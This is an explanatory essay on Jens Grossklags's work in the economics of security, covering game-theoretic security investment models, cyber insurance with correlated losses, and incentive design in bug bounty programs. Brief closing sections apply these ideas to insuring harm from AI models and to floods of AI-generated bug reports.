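# Jens Grossklags on the economics of security and its lessons for AI systems

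## How shared risk shapes spending on security

Jens Grossklags is a computer scientist who uses game theory, experiments and field data to study how people and firms spend on security. He has been professor of Cyber Trust at the Technical University of Munich since January 2017. He completed his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2009, and the Technical University of Munich's biography, *Prof. Jens Grossklags, Ph.D*, lists the economist Hal Varian among his advisers.

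The economics of security starts from the fact that the safety of one computer depends partly on what the owners of other computers do. Someone who never installs software updates may suffer little, even while criminals use their computer to send spam to thousands of strangers. The harm to those strangers is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that isn't reflected in the price of the choice that causes it. Protection can also be a public good, which means that everyone in a group benefits from it whether or not they contribute. Members can then free-ride by enjoying the protection while leaving others to provide it.

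In *Secure or Insure?* (2008), Grossklags, Christin and Chuang applied these ideas to a puzzle about ordinary computer users. People said in surveys that they wanted to prevent attacks, and the tools were mostly available, yet the vast majority of systems lacked comprehensive precautions such as updates, spyware removal and sound backups. Most earlier research had treated security as a single sum of money. Grossklags and his co-authors divided it into self-protection, such as a firewall, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and self-insurance, such as a backup, which lowers one's own loss when an attack does succeed.

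The distinction between self-protection and self-insurance comes from outside computing. Ehrlich and Becker (1972) introduced it in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* to compare both kinds of spending with buying insurance. It matters for networks because a backup helps only its owner and works however careless the neighbors are. A firewall may also protect the neighbors, but their carelessness may make it useless.

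### The payoff and the five games

Each of N players in the model chooses how much to protect and how much to self-insure. A player's expected payoff is

U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

A player starts with money M and faces an attack with probability p, losing L if the attack succeeds. The player chooses a protection effort e and a self-insurance level s, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. A successful attack costs the player nothing if s is 1. The contribution function H turns all players' protection efforts into the protection each one receives, and no attack succeeds if H is 1. A player with no defense expects to lose pL.

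The model's main results depend on H, the rule for combining players' contributions to protection. Economists had long assumed that a public good is the sum of what people contribute, until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined cases where only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to the reliability of computer systems, mostly with two agents and no self-insurance. Grossklags and colleagues extended them to any number of players, gave each player the option to self-insure, and added two "weakest-target" games that they had not found formalized in the literature.

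| Game | Protection H that a player receives | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The average of all efforts | An attacker tries to slow a file transfer that many machines share |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort in the group | One weak password opens a whole company network |
| Best shot | The highest effort in the group | A censor must remove every copy of a document, so one safe copy is enough |
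| Weakest target, without mitigation | 0 for whoever has the lowest effort, 1 for everyone else | A spammer takes over whichever machines are easiest to break into |
| Weakest target, with mitigation | The player's own effort e for whoever has the lowest, 1 for everyone else | An attacker exploits one particular flaw that has an easy fix |

(In the last game the paper prints H as 1 − e for the weakest player. Its own payoff formula requires e, which is also the only reading under which more effort helps.)

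The analysis compares two outcomes in each game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices with the highest total payoff across all players, which a planner would impose if everyone had to obey. The difference in total payoff between the two is how much the group loses when each player decides individually.

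### Where players protect too little

In a game with ten players, suppose each has an expected loss pL of 10, a protection cost b of 2 and a self-insurance cost c of 6. Under total effort, a player who protects fully raises the average protection level by a tenth, which lowers every player's expected loss by pL/N = 1. The group gains 10, but the player who spent 2 gains only 1, so nobody protects. Since self-insurance costs less than the expected loss, everybody self-insures at 6 each, although universal protection would have cost them 2 each.

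If the price of self-insurance rises to 12, it is no longer worth buying either. All ten players stay passive and expect to lose 10 each, even though protection still costs only 2. The result depends on group size, because with these numbers a player's own return from protection exceeds its cost only in groups of four or fewer. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that under total effort the equilibrium almost always has less protection than the optimum.

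For this case, Varian proposes a fine equal to everyone else's losses, paid when the system fails by the agent who could have prevented the failure most cheaply. The fine gives that agent a reason to weigh those losses in advance. This kind of strict liability does not generally work under the weakest-link rule, so Varian turns to a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a party that fell short of it pays.

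In the weakest-link game, the difficulty is instead trust. Effort above the group's minimum adds no protection, so in equilibrium everyone who protects does so at the same level. With the original numbers, a common effort of e costs each player 10 − 8e, counting both the spending and the remaining risk, while self-insurance costs 6. Protection therefore holds only if the lowest effort exceeds (pL − c)/(pL − b) = 0.5. Any common level above 0.5 is an equilibrium, even a poor one. In a group that settles at 0.6, each member pays 5.2, and none can do better alone because raising one's own effort does not raise the minimum. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to self-insure.

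Large groups have particular trouble staying at full protection. If each player has a 1% chance of defecting, meaning they make no effort at all, at least one of 100 players will defect 63% of the time. Grossklags and colleagues write that "the slightest rumor" of a defection is enough to make everyone retreat to self-insurance, which is right for large groups but too strong for small ones. With ten players and the same 1% chance, a player who protects fully expects to pay about 2.9, well under the 6 that self-insurance costs. With 100 players, the expected cost rises to about 8.3, so self-insurance is cheaper.

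Self-insurance caps the damage when coordination fails, but it also makes leaving the common level of protection attractive. If self-insurance cost more than 10, the threshold of 0.5 would disappear and any common level of protection would be stable.

### Where players protect too much

Selfish players do not always underspend on protection. In weakest-target games, the externality is negative instead of positive, because protecting one player harms another. The attacker wants the easiest victim, so when one player installs better defenses, the attacker moves on to the next player.

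Now suppose there are still ten players, with pL = 10 and c = 6, but the cost of protection b rises to 8. (At b = 2, the paper's formula would give efforts of up to 3, above the permitted maximum of 1.) The version without mitigation then has no stable set of fixed choices. The player with the lowest effort gains by moving slightly above the next player, who then has the same reason to move. Eventually protection becomes so expensive that a player does better by dropping to zero effort and self-insuring. The others can then reduce their effort, and the cycle begins again.

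The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with odds that leave each of them indifferent between the options in use. Each player self-insures about 5.5% of the time and otherwise picks a protection effort between 0 and 0.75. Self-insuring always costs 6, and every other option in the mix must be equally good, so the expected cost is 6 for each player and 60 for the group. Of the group's 60, roughly 51 goes on protection, 3 on self-insurance and 6 on uninsured losses.

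A planner would have one player make no effort, self-insure at a cost of 6 and serve as the target. The other nine would make an effort barely above zero, just enough not to be the weakest, so the whole group would spend about 6. Grossklags and colleagues point out that the target could instead be a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Where no decoy is possible, somebody has to be the "sacrificial lamb," and they discuss altruism, heroism and deference to authority as reasons a player might accept. Compensation would also be a reason to accept. If the ten players shared the cost, each would pay 0.6 instead of 6.

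Mitigation reduces this effect but does not reverse it. Full effort now stops the attacker completely, and with b back at 2, the only equilibrium in fixed choices is for everyone to protect fully, at a total cost of 20. The planner would still prefer one insured target, at a total cost of 6, and would order everyone to protect only if protection cost less than 0.6 per player. A group's security spending is therefore a poor measure of how well it is doing. Pushing everyone to protect more would help the ten players under total effort, but in the weakest-target game without mitigation it would mostly increase what players spend to avoid being the weakest target.

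### Does best shot really have no protection equilibrium?

The paper's most surprising claim is that the best-shot game has no protection equilibrium. The reasoning is that if nobody protects, every player has a reason to start, but once everybody protects, each player would rather stop and rely on the others. Identical players who move at the same time therefore keep switching between protecting and not protecting forever.

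That argument rules out only outcomes in which all players make the same definite choice, so one player could still protect while nine free-ride. With b = 2, c = 6 and pL = 10, the protector pays 2 and would face a cost of 6 or an expected loss of 10 if they stopped. The other nine pay nothing and are perfectly safe. No one gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same holds whenever b is below both c and pL. There are ten such equilibria, one for each possible protector, and each costs the group 2, the same amount a planner would spend. Varian had already described the best-shot outcome as having a single contributor.

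Grossklags, Christin and Chuang partly make this correction in their 2008 follow-up, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*. They repeat the original claim for identical players. But when they analyze players who differ, they find the equilibrium with one protector, and remark that with identical players such equilibria "are not reached" in synchronized play. This remark is more accurate than the original claim because the equilibria do exist, but ten identical players have no way to determine which of them should pay.

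Not knowing can cost the group a lot. If each of the ten players protects at random, with the probability that leaves them indifferent between protecting and not (about 16%), nobody protects 17% of the time. The group's expected cost is then 20, ten times the cost of one designated protector. So the paper's practical conclusion, that a planner would help most in best shot among the three older games, holds despite the error in its claim. This is consistent with Hirshleifer's finding that the best-shot rule worsens the undersupply of a public good and the weakest-link rule lessens it.

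### Relaxing the assumptions

The 2008 results assume that players are identical and risk-neutral (they care only about average outcomes), that costs rise linearly with effort, and that everyone moves at once. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt, so p stays the same however well the players defend themselves.

The follow-up paper dropped the first assumption and found that differences among players can help or hurt security. Under the weakest-link rule, they hurt it. The player with the strongest preference for self-insurance determines the threshold for everyone, and a single player who finds self-insurance cheaper than protection makes full protection unreachable. One such player also eliminates the full-protection equilibrium in the weakest-target game with mitigation. Under total effort, differences make the group more stable, because one player's change of strategy is less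 likely to lead others to change theirs. In the best-shot game, differences can determine who protects, for instance when one player has far more to lose. But Grossklags and colleagues show that if players start from random effort levels, the chance of arriving at a single protector approaches zero as the group grows.

Varian had analyzed games in which players move in turn some years earlier. In the weakest-link game, taking turns leads players to the best available equilibrium, since the first mover knows that the second will match. In the total-effort game, taking turns produces the same reliability or less, because the first mover can sometimes commit to doing nothing. Varian also sketched an attacker who responds to defenses and gives up when the defender's ratio of costs to benefits is better than the attacker's. Grossklags and Neal Fultz published a model with a strategic attacker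 in 2009.

The follow-up kept the assumptions of risk neutrality and linear costs. Grossklags and colleagues expected the main patterns to hold without them. It is plausible that the results would keep their direction, but less plausible that they would stay as sharp, because linear costs are a large part of why players in these games so often choose all or nothing. Varian assumed that extra effort brings diminishing returns and found intermediate levels of effort.

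A more basic assumption is that players work out their best response. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang tested this in a small pilot experiment, reported in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*. They seated Berkeley students at separated computers and gave each student two sliders, one for protection and one for self-insurance. Protection and self-insurance cost the same, and a session ran for 150 five-second rounds, with an attack in about one round in three. The students did not know how many others were in their group, what the others were doing, or that the weakest-link rule applied. They learned only whether an attack had occurred in the last round, how it had ended, and their own results.

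Theory predicted that each group would settle on full protection or full self-insurance, but none of the three did. In one pair, one player changed settings every few rounds, often moving both sliders together, while the other usually moved one at a time. The second pair reached high protection, and few attacks succeeded after round 50, yet both players kept paying for a lot of self-insurance they hardly needed. In the group of three, one student quickly chose low protection and high self-insurance, tried the reverse around round 65, suffered a breach and immediately switched back. Another found roughly the same strategy after long experimenting. The third never adapted, although at least one partner kept protection low from round 30 onward.

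A pilot with seven people in three sessions cannot establish much, and the authors presented it as preparation for a larger study. Setting the costs equal (b = c) also made protection as fragile as possible, because it then survives only if everyone stays at the maximum. Still, the contrast with earlier experiments is informative. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in sequence, and their results strongly confirmed the theory. Weakest-link experiments without self-insurance or random attacks had usually converged too. The Berkeley students had a harder problem and much less information, which is closer to the position of someone deciding whether to install an update.

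Two papers from 2009 distinguish between not knowing other users' risks and not understanding that users' security is interdependent. Both model one expert among naive users who ignore this interdependence. In *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags and Johnson calculated that knowing the others' risks never raises the expert's expected payoff by more than 18%. In *The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games*, Grossklags, Johnson and Christin concluded that failing to understand the interdependence lowers payoffs significantly in groups of any size.

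## Cyber insurance and correlated losses

Players in the 2008 games could self-insure, for instance with backups, which make a loss smaller, but they could not buy market insurance. Market insurance transfers the loss to an insurer, who charges a premium and pools the loss with those of other clients. Whether it improves security depends largely on whether clients who protect themselves pay lower premiums.

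### When insurance supports protection

Johnson, Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *Security Games with Market Insurance*, added a policy to the weakest-link game, in which the least careful player determines everyone's protection. They also made the players risk-averse, meaning that they would pay more than their expected loss to avoid uncertainty. The insurer makes no profit and charges exactly the expected loss,

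π = pL(1 − H)

where p, L and H have the same meaning as in the 2008 games. The insurer sees every player's effort, so a player who lets the group's minimum fall pays a higher premium at once.

Suppose each player has 100 and, as the paper assumes, would lose all of it in a successful attack. The chance of an attack is 20%, full protection costs 5 and full self-insurance costs 15. In one equilibrium, everyone protects fully, and in another, everyone self-insures fully. The policy adds a range of equilibria in which players protect partially and insure the remaining risk. If everyone's protection effort is 0.5, each pays 2.5 for protection and 10 for the premium. A player who stopped protecting would save 2.5, but the premium would double to 20. Without an insurance market, players at this level would switch to full self-insurance and stop protecting, so the market raises security in this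 case.

If self-insurance costs 30 instead, another equilibrium is for everyone to buy full cover at 20 and spend nothing on protection, because no player can raise the group's minimum level of protection alone. Insurance then replaces self-insurance, and each player pays 20 even though protection at 5 each would solve the problem. If a policy and self-insurance cost the same, players can combine them in any proportion. The condition for a full-protection equilibrium is the same with or without the insurance market. Johnson and colleagues conclude that market insurance is a substitute for expensive self-insurance and a complement to cheap, partial protection.

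Other work is less hopeful. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) models insurers as advisers who guide firms toward the right level of security, and finds that this may reduce total security spending. In *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a review of the evidence that calls cyber insurance "a weak form of governance at present." According to that review, insurers rarely require basic security procedures and offer discounts too small to matter much. The 2011 result, by contrast, requires premiums that match each client's effort exactly. It also leaves out insurer profit and correlation between losses.

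### Why shared software is hard to insure

Losses are correlated when a shared weakness makes them likely to hit many parties at once. An insurer with 100 policies, each with a 5% chance per year of a €100,000 claim, expects five claims a year whether or not its clients share a weakness.

Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 5% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the risks are independent, €1.3 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 2,000. If all the clients run the same software, and a flaw in it is the only source of claims, there are no claims in 19 years out of 20 and 100 claims in the twentieth, so the insurer needs €10 million. If holding capital beyond the average loss costs 5% a year, the break-even premium is about €5,400 per client in the independent case and €9,750 in the correlated one, although the average loss is the same. Signing up more clients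 with the same software doesn't reduce the capital needed per client, because the largest possible loss grows in proportion to the number of clients.

Companies that run different software can still have correlated losses, because an attacker can use one company to reach its partners. Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2014), in *The Complexity of Estimating Systematic Risk in Networks*, studied a model in which an attacker breaks into each node of a network with some probability, and each break-in may spread to direct neighbors but no further. They proved that computing the probabilities of different total losses is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every network. But simulation works well. On a 300-node network, 50,000 simulated attacks took less than 14 seconds on a desktop computer.

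In *Estimating Systematic Risk in Real-World Networks* (2014), Laszka, Johnson and colleagues simulated such attacks on two real networks, one of 41,000 autonomous systems (the separately run networks that make up the internet) and one of 1.2 million Facebook users. Each node had a 0.5% chance of being compromised directly and, once compromised, a 10% chance of compromising each neighbor. In *On the Assessment of Systematic Risk in Networked Systems* (2018), Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags used a smaller example of 600 artificial nodes, with a 1% chance of direct compromise. The reserves in the table, measured in compromised nodes, are the funds beyond expected losses that an insurer needs to keep its chance of ruin at 0.1%.

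| Network | Expected losses | Reserve if losses were independent | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 artificial nodes | 10.8 | 11.2 | 24.2 |
| 41,000 autonomous systems | 319 | 56 | 421 |
| 1.2 million Facebook users | 34,149 | 563 | 2,265 |

An insurer that assumed the 600 nodes' losses were independent would face a 3.1% chance of ruin instead of its target of 0.1%. For the Facebook network, the chance is 30.6% according to the 2014 paper. If losses follow a bell curve, the paper's mean and standard deviation suggest about 22%, which is still about 200 times the target.

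An insurer could easily make this mistake, because small samples hide the correlation. When Laszka and colleagues drew random samples of 30 or 60 nodes from a network of 600, the losses looked almost exactly independent. Two clients picked at random seldom share a neighbor, so an insurer with few clients may not notice the problem until its client base grows.

The 2014 study offers a way around this. For a random sample of n nodes, the variance of the number of losses is close to

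ACn² + C(1 − C)n

where C is the average risk per node and A measures how strongly losses cluster. The second term is ordinary bad luck, which matters less and less as an insurer grows. The first comes from correlation and grows with the square of n. With the values for autonomous systems, it overtakes the second at about 3,100 clients. An insurer could in principle estimate A and C from small samples, then multiply the square root of the variance by a constant to find its reserve.

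Insurers probably have too little real loss data to detect this correlation. With 100 autonomous systems as clients, it adds only about 3% to the variance, and telling that apart from chance would take thousands of observations. A simulation can produce that many, but an insurer gets one new set of results a year, and attackers and software keep changing. The 2014 study also gives simpler advice that needs much less data, which is to choose clients as close to randomly as possible and spread them across countries.

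The model in the 2018 paper also allows break-ins to spread beyond direct neighbors. When attacks spread very easily, they hit nearly everyone, so the premium approaches the full loss and insurance is pointless. Pricing is hardest when attacks spread moderately easily, because the same attack may die out or reach a large part of the network.

### Should insurers pay for safer software?

Insurers commonly offer discounts to clients who buy firewalls or hire auditors. Laszka and Grossklags (2015), in *Should Cyber-Insurance Providers Invest in Software Security?*, argue that these discounts reduce individual incidents, which an insurer with many clients can absorb anyway, but do little about flaws in software that all those clients use. They propose that insurers stop giving the discounts and spend the extra premium income on making widely used software more secure. An insurer could fund software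 companies, hire developers for open-source projects or reward outsiders who report flaws.

The insurer pays for all of this. Its clients have fewer incidents, and home users and uninsured businesses with the same software benefit for free. The investment is worthwhile for the insurer if it raises profit, which is premium income minus expected claims, the investment itself, administration and the cost of holding reserves.

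Laszka and Grossklags simulated an insurer with 1,500 client companies, each using three of 15 software products. Each product had roughly a 10% chance of a flaw that attackers would exploit before a patch arrived, and that chance fell exponentially with investment. Without investment, the insurer expected claims of 7,032 and needed a reserve of 3,478. Spending 7.5 on each product reduced expected claims to 5,536 and the reserve to 515.

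Profit rose less sharply, from 810 to at most 972. The best strategy added money in small steps, each time to the product where it raised profit most. Dividing the money evenly did almost as well, at 962, but putting it all into the most popular product yielded only 840, because flaws in the other 14 could still cause mass claims. With even spending, the smaller reserve saves roughly 150 a year at the paper's 5% interest rate, compared with an investment of about 110. The insurer also pays fewer claims, but safer companies will pay less for cover, so lower premium income offsets most of the saving on claims.

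The insurer's gain depends on clients remaining risky for other reasons. In the simulation, each company had a 40% to 60% chance of an incident unrelated to shared software. If that chance were 5%, eliminating software flaws would cut the most the insurer could charge above expected claims from 0.57 to 0.14 for a typical company in the model, with wealth of 15 and a possible loss of 7.5. Across 1,500 companies, the insurer would lose about 650 of this income, while the smaller reserve would save it at most about 390. A monopolist that removes too much risk therefore reduces demand for its own insurance. This problem is smaller if premiums adjust slowly, and Laszka and Grossklags note that the insurer's profit would be higher with fixed premiums.

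Competition is a further difficulty. If one insurer pays to fix a popular product, its rivals' clients also become safer, and the rivals can undercut it because they have no investment to recover. Safer software is then a public good among insurers, and each has an incentive to let the others pay for it. Laszka and Grossklags show only that the approach can work for a monopolist, and leave competing insurers to future work. Insurers could fund the fixes jointly, but they would need a way to make everyone contribute.

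Making software vendors liable for flaws would put the cost on the companies best placed to fix them. But Woods, a lecturer in cyber security at the University of Edinburgh, warns that vendors might pass the cost to an insurer and go on writing software as before.

### Clients who overstate their security

An insurer that wants to reward good security has to know which clients have it. Laszka, Panaousis and Grossklags (2018), in *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game*, model a client who knows its own security level and can report any level to the insurer. The insurer knows only how common each level is. It can accept the report or pay for an audit that reveals the client's actual level, then names a premium that the client accepts or rejects.

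In their numerical example, each client has wealth of 10 and could lose 5. Its chance of avoiding an incident is 50%, 65%, 80% or 95%. Half of all clients are at the two lowest levels, but in equilibrium no client reports being at either. The insurer never audits a client who reports 80% or less. If an audit costs less than 0.22, about 16% of the average client's expected loss, the insurer audits every client who reports 95%. If an audit costs more, it audits none of them.

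Lying is so common partly because it carries no penalty in this model. When an audit exposes a false report, the insurer charges the highest premium that the client would accept at its true level, which leaves the client no worse off than it would be without insurance. Real insurers can be harsher and refuse to pay a claim.

In *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, Panda, Woods, Laszka, Panaousis and colleagues (2019) model an insurer that grants a discount on the client's word and decides whether to audit only after a breach. As a penalty, the insurer pays nothing if an audit shows that the client lied. Auditing is worthwhile when the share of false reports among claims from clients with the discount, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the audit. For a loss of €1 million and an audit costing €50,000, more than 5% of those reports would have to be false. The insurer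 also saves the cost of auditing clients who never make a claim.

Their interviews suggest that the problem is real. Of nine underwriters in the UK, eight relied on forms that applicants filled in themselves, three used external audits and one used on-site audits. Discounts for security measures could reach 25% of the premium, which gives applicants good reason to exaggerate. The drawback of checking after a breach is that the model does not distinguish carelessness from fraud. A company that mistakenly believed it had installed every update could find after a breach that it has no cover.

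### Insuring harm from AI systems

Many businesses may rely on one AI model, much as the companies in Laszka and Grossklags's simulation rely on the same software, but applying their work to AI is an inference. An April 2026 copy of TUM's list of Grossklags's publications has no title since 2021 on insuring harm from AI. The closest is a 2022 paper with Kasper that models cyber damages using insurance prices.

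In the earlier example with 100 policies, suppose the clients are divided evenly among five AI models, and each model independently has a 5% chance of a failure that harms all its users. The insurer then needs enough money for 60 claims to keep its chance of ruin below 0.1%, compared with 100 claims if everyone uses one model and 13 if the clients' risks are independent. If the five models share training data or methods, they may fail together, which reduces the benefit of spreading clients among them.

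Insurers could find it harder to pay for fixes to AI models than to ordinary software. An insurer can hire programmers to repair an open-source product, but only the developer can change a closed AI model. The insurer could still fund tests or reward people who report failures, but it would depend on the developer to act on the findings.

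## Bug bounties and the cost of checking reports

A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a product. Netscape started an early one in 1995. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) divides the process into four stages: a finder submits a flaw, reviewers check the report, the vendor fixes the flaw, and the finder gets a reward.

Finders spend time searching and earn nothing if they fail. The vendor pays for the bounty, the repair and the checking of every report. Users remain exposed until they install the fix. A report is invalid if the flaw it describes is not real, is already known or is not eligible for a bounty. The vendor still has to pay for checking it, so a finder who submits an invalid report imposes an externality on the vendor.

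### What draws finders to a program

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu compared two early markets in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (2015). On HackerOne, an American platform, 99 organizations ran public programs, and each set its own rules. On Wooyun, a Chinese platform, finders could report flaws in almost any organization's website, and the report became public if the organization did not respond within 45 days. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, Wooyun covered about 70 times as many organizations, but many of them, especially smaller sites, were not prepared to handle the reports.

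On HackerOne, an expected reward $100 higher was associated with about three more reports a month, according to the summary of the 2015 result in the slides for a later project, *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. This is a correlation, and programs that pay well may attract finders for other reasons too.

Google's program is a better test, because Google raised its top rewards by about 200% in July 2024 after more than a decade with little change. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the program then received about 13 more bugs a month, a 37% rise. They could not establish that the higher rewards caused the overall increase, but high-value bugs became more common. The number of new finders did not rise, although a few very productive ones joined.

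Many HackerOne programs in the 2015 study received fewer reports over time, which Zhao and Grossklags took as a sign of improving security, though it could also mean that finders had left. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public HackerOne programs and found that most discoveries came within weeks of a program's launch. The discovery rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so it was about 40% as high in week ten as in week one. There were exceptions, such as Twitter's program, where the rate stayed almost constant.

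Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. If, for example, each bug is 80% as likely to be found as the one before and pays 10% more, the expected reward falls by 12% each time, and after five discoveries it is about half what it was at the start. A new program soon looks more attractive, and during the study one opened about every two months.

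Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of bugs grew more than proportionally with the number of finders, which suggests that a vendor should enroll as many finders as it can. But a bigger crowd also sends more invalid reports.

### Why finders submit without checking

Invalid reports were common from early on. Bugcrowd, another platform, classified 34.5% of submissions to its public programs between January 2013 and June 2015 as invalid, and HackerOne reported 54% before it took measures against them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) gives these figures and offers the first theoretical model of the remedies.

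A finder in the model spends time t searching and time v checking. Searching turns up D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. Checking settles whether I(v) of them are real. The finder discards those that turn out to be false and submits everything else, including whatever is still unchecked. The finder's payoff is

bΦD(t) − W(t + v)

where b is the bounty for a valid report and W is the value of the finder's time. The vendor's payoff is

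(V − b)ΦD(t) − C[ΦD(t) + (1 − Φ)(D(t) − I(v))]

where V is the value of a valid report and C is the cost of processing any report. The square brackets contain the total number of reports, valid and invalid.

The finder submits every real flaw whether or not they have checked it, so checking takes time without earning them another bounty. Their best choice is not to check at all (v = 0). A higher bounty does not help, because it pays for more searching, which also brings in more invalid reports.

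In the paper's numerical example, V is 10, C and W are 1, and one discovery in five is real. Searching yields D = ln(10t + 1) and checking yields I = ln(20v + 1), so both have diminishing returns. Without any policy on invalid reports, the vendor's best bounty is 2.07. A hundred identical finders then submit 28 valid reports and 114 invalid ones. Each valid report is worth 10 to the vendor, which pays 2.07 in bounty, 1 to process the report, and 4 to process the four invalid reports that come with it, leaving 2.93.

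Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies. A vendor can accept reports only from finders with a good record, as with HackerOne's "Signal Requirements", or cap the number of reports per finder, as with its "Rate Limiter". HackerOne said these two measures together cut the share of invalid reports to around 25%. The third remedy, which they propose themselves, is a "validation reward". In the version they analyze, the vendor deducts a charge from a finder's earnings for each invalid report. The table applies the paper's formulas to the hundred finders, with the bounty kept at 2.07.

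| Policy | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Vendor's payoff | Finders' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 114 | 83 | 27 |
| At least 74% of a finder's reports must be valid | 21 | 8 | 141 | 17 |
| At most 0.2 reports per finder | 19 | 1 | 129 | 16 |
| Charge of 0.2 per invalid report | 20 | 0 | 141 | 16 |

All three policies raise the vendor's payoff, by 70%, 55% and 69%. The cap is the easiest to get wrong. If the vendor halves it to 0.1, its payoff drops to 69, less than it would get with no policy.

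The charge works because it gives the finder a reason to check. At first, a finder can check 20 discoveries per unit of time, and 16 of them will be false. Checking is therefore worthwhile once the charge exceeds 1/16, or about 0.06. (The paper's text gives this value as 0.66, which doesn't fit its formula.) At a charge of 0.2, the finders check everything.

If the bounty stays fixed, every remedy reduces the number of valid reports and leaves finders worse off. The vendor can avoid both effects by sharing its savings with finders. If it raises the bounty to about 3.5 and the charge to about 0.37, the same formulas give 31 valid reports and no invalid ones. The vendor's payoff rises to 169 and the finders' to 54, about twice what each was without a policy.

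The charge has a larger advantage when some finders check more slowly than others. Laszka and colleagues added a second group that is much slower at checking and let the vendor choose the best bounty for each policy. The record requirement then improved the vendor's payoff by 31%, the cap by 13% and the charge by 52%. A uniform requirement forces slow checkers to spend a lot of time checking or to leave. The best charge is again about 0.37, with a bounty of about 3.5. At that level, the fast checkers check everything, while the slow ones check nothing and pay the charge out of the higher bounty. The vendor earns as much from the slow group as it did without a policy, so its whole gain comes from the fast group.

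The model assumes that the vendor always judges reports correctly. In practice, a vendor could charge a finder for reporting a real flaw that it failed to understand. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), which Grossklags co-authored, suggests that this risk is considerable. The researchers asked 56 finders to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. The worst problems were in communication, such as slow responses and disputes over how vendors graded reports.

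Finders rated rewards and opportunities to learn as the most important benefits. When choosing between programs, they cared most about scope, meaning which products and flaws a program covers. Reputation was among their least important motives, which is surprising because the platforms rely on it heavily. The larger survey mostly reached people with a recent public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, so it is weaker evidence about beginners or people who had given up.

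### What a valid report is worth

In the 2016 model, all valid reports have the same average value, but some prevent an attack and others describe a flaw that no attacker would have found. Atefi, Sivagnanam, Grossklags and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the difference in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox, from both outside finders and the vendors' own teams. They looked at how often a second person independently reported the same flaw, because an attacker may also find a flaw that others often rediscover.

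| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found again | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside finders | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in development versions, which mostly testers use, than in the stable versions that the public uses. This would mean that testing before release removes the easy flaws. The raw Chromium figures suggest the opposite, but the stable version had over six times as many outside finders, and its flaws stayed open over six times as long. In Firefox, finders rediscovered more flaws in development versions even though fewer people were looking, but they also had more time to find them. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on weighing these factors informally.

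Rediscoveries were most common soon after the first report and then became rarer, though some came much later. This suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for years. Quick repair matters most for the flaws that are easy to find.

Outside finders also reported different kinds of flaws from the vendors' own teams, so the bounties bought reports that the vendors were not already getting. But the outside reports also differed from the flaws that attackers exploited. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable versions, compared with 79% of outside reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. The samples are small, but if attackers do look for different flaws, rediscovery by other finders is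 an imperfect guide to what attackers will find. Vendors could also get more from their bounties by paying extra for the kinds of flaws that attackers use.

### When AI writes the reports

The studies that extend this work to AI are by other authors. AI tools have made it much easier to produce a report that looks plausible. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite a 334% increase in Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks. They also note that curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Months earlier, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had acknowledged that even reducing the reward would discourage some highly skilled bug finders.

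The 2016 model helps explain why a project might close its program. On average, a report is worth ΦV to the vendor and costs C to process, so the program loses money whatever bounty it pays if the valid share, Φ, is below C/V. In the numerical example, that limit is 10%. If AI-generated submissions reduced the valid share from 20% to 5%, each valid report would still be worth 10, but it would arrive with 19 invalid ones, and processing all 20 would cost 20.

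Platforms have responded with rules similar to the remedies of 2016. Immunefi limits new finders to one report a day until one earns a payment. The Node.js project's program on HackerOne doesn't accept reports from finders without a track record. Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if a report is spam or low-effort AI output. The deposit closely resembles the charge for invalid reports, except that Cantina refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith.

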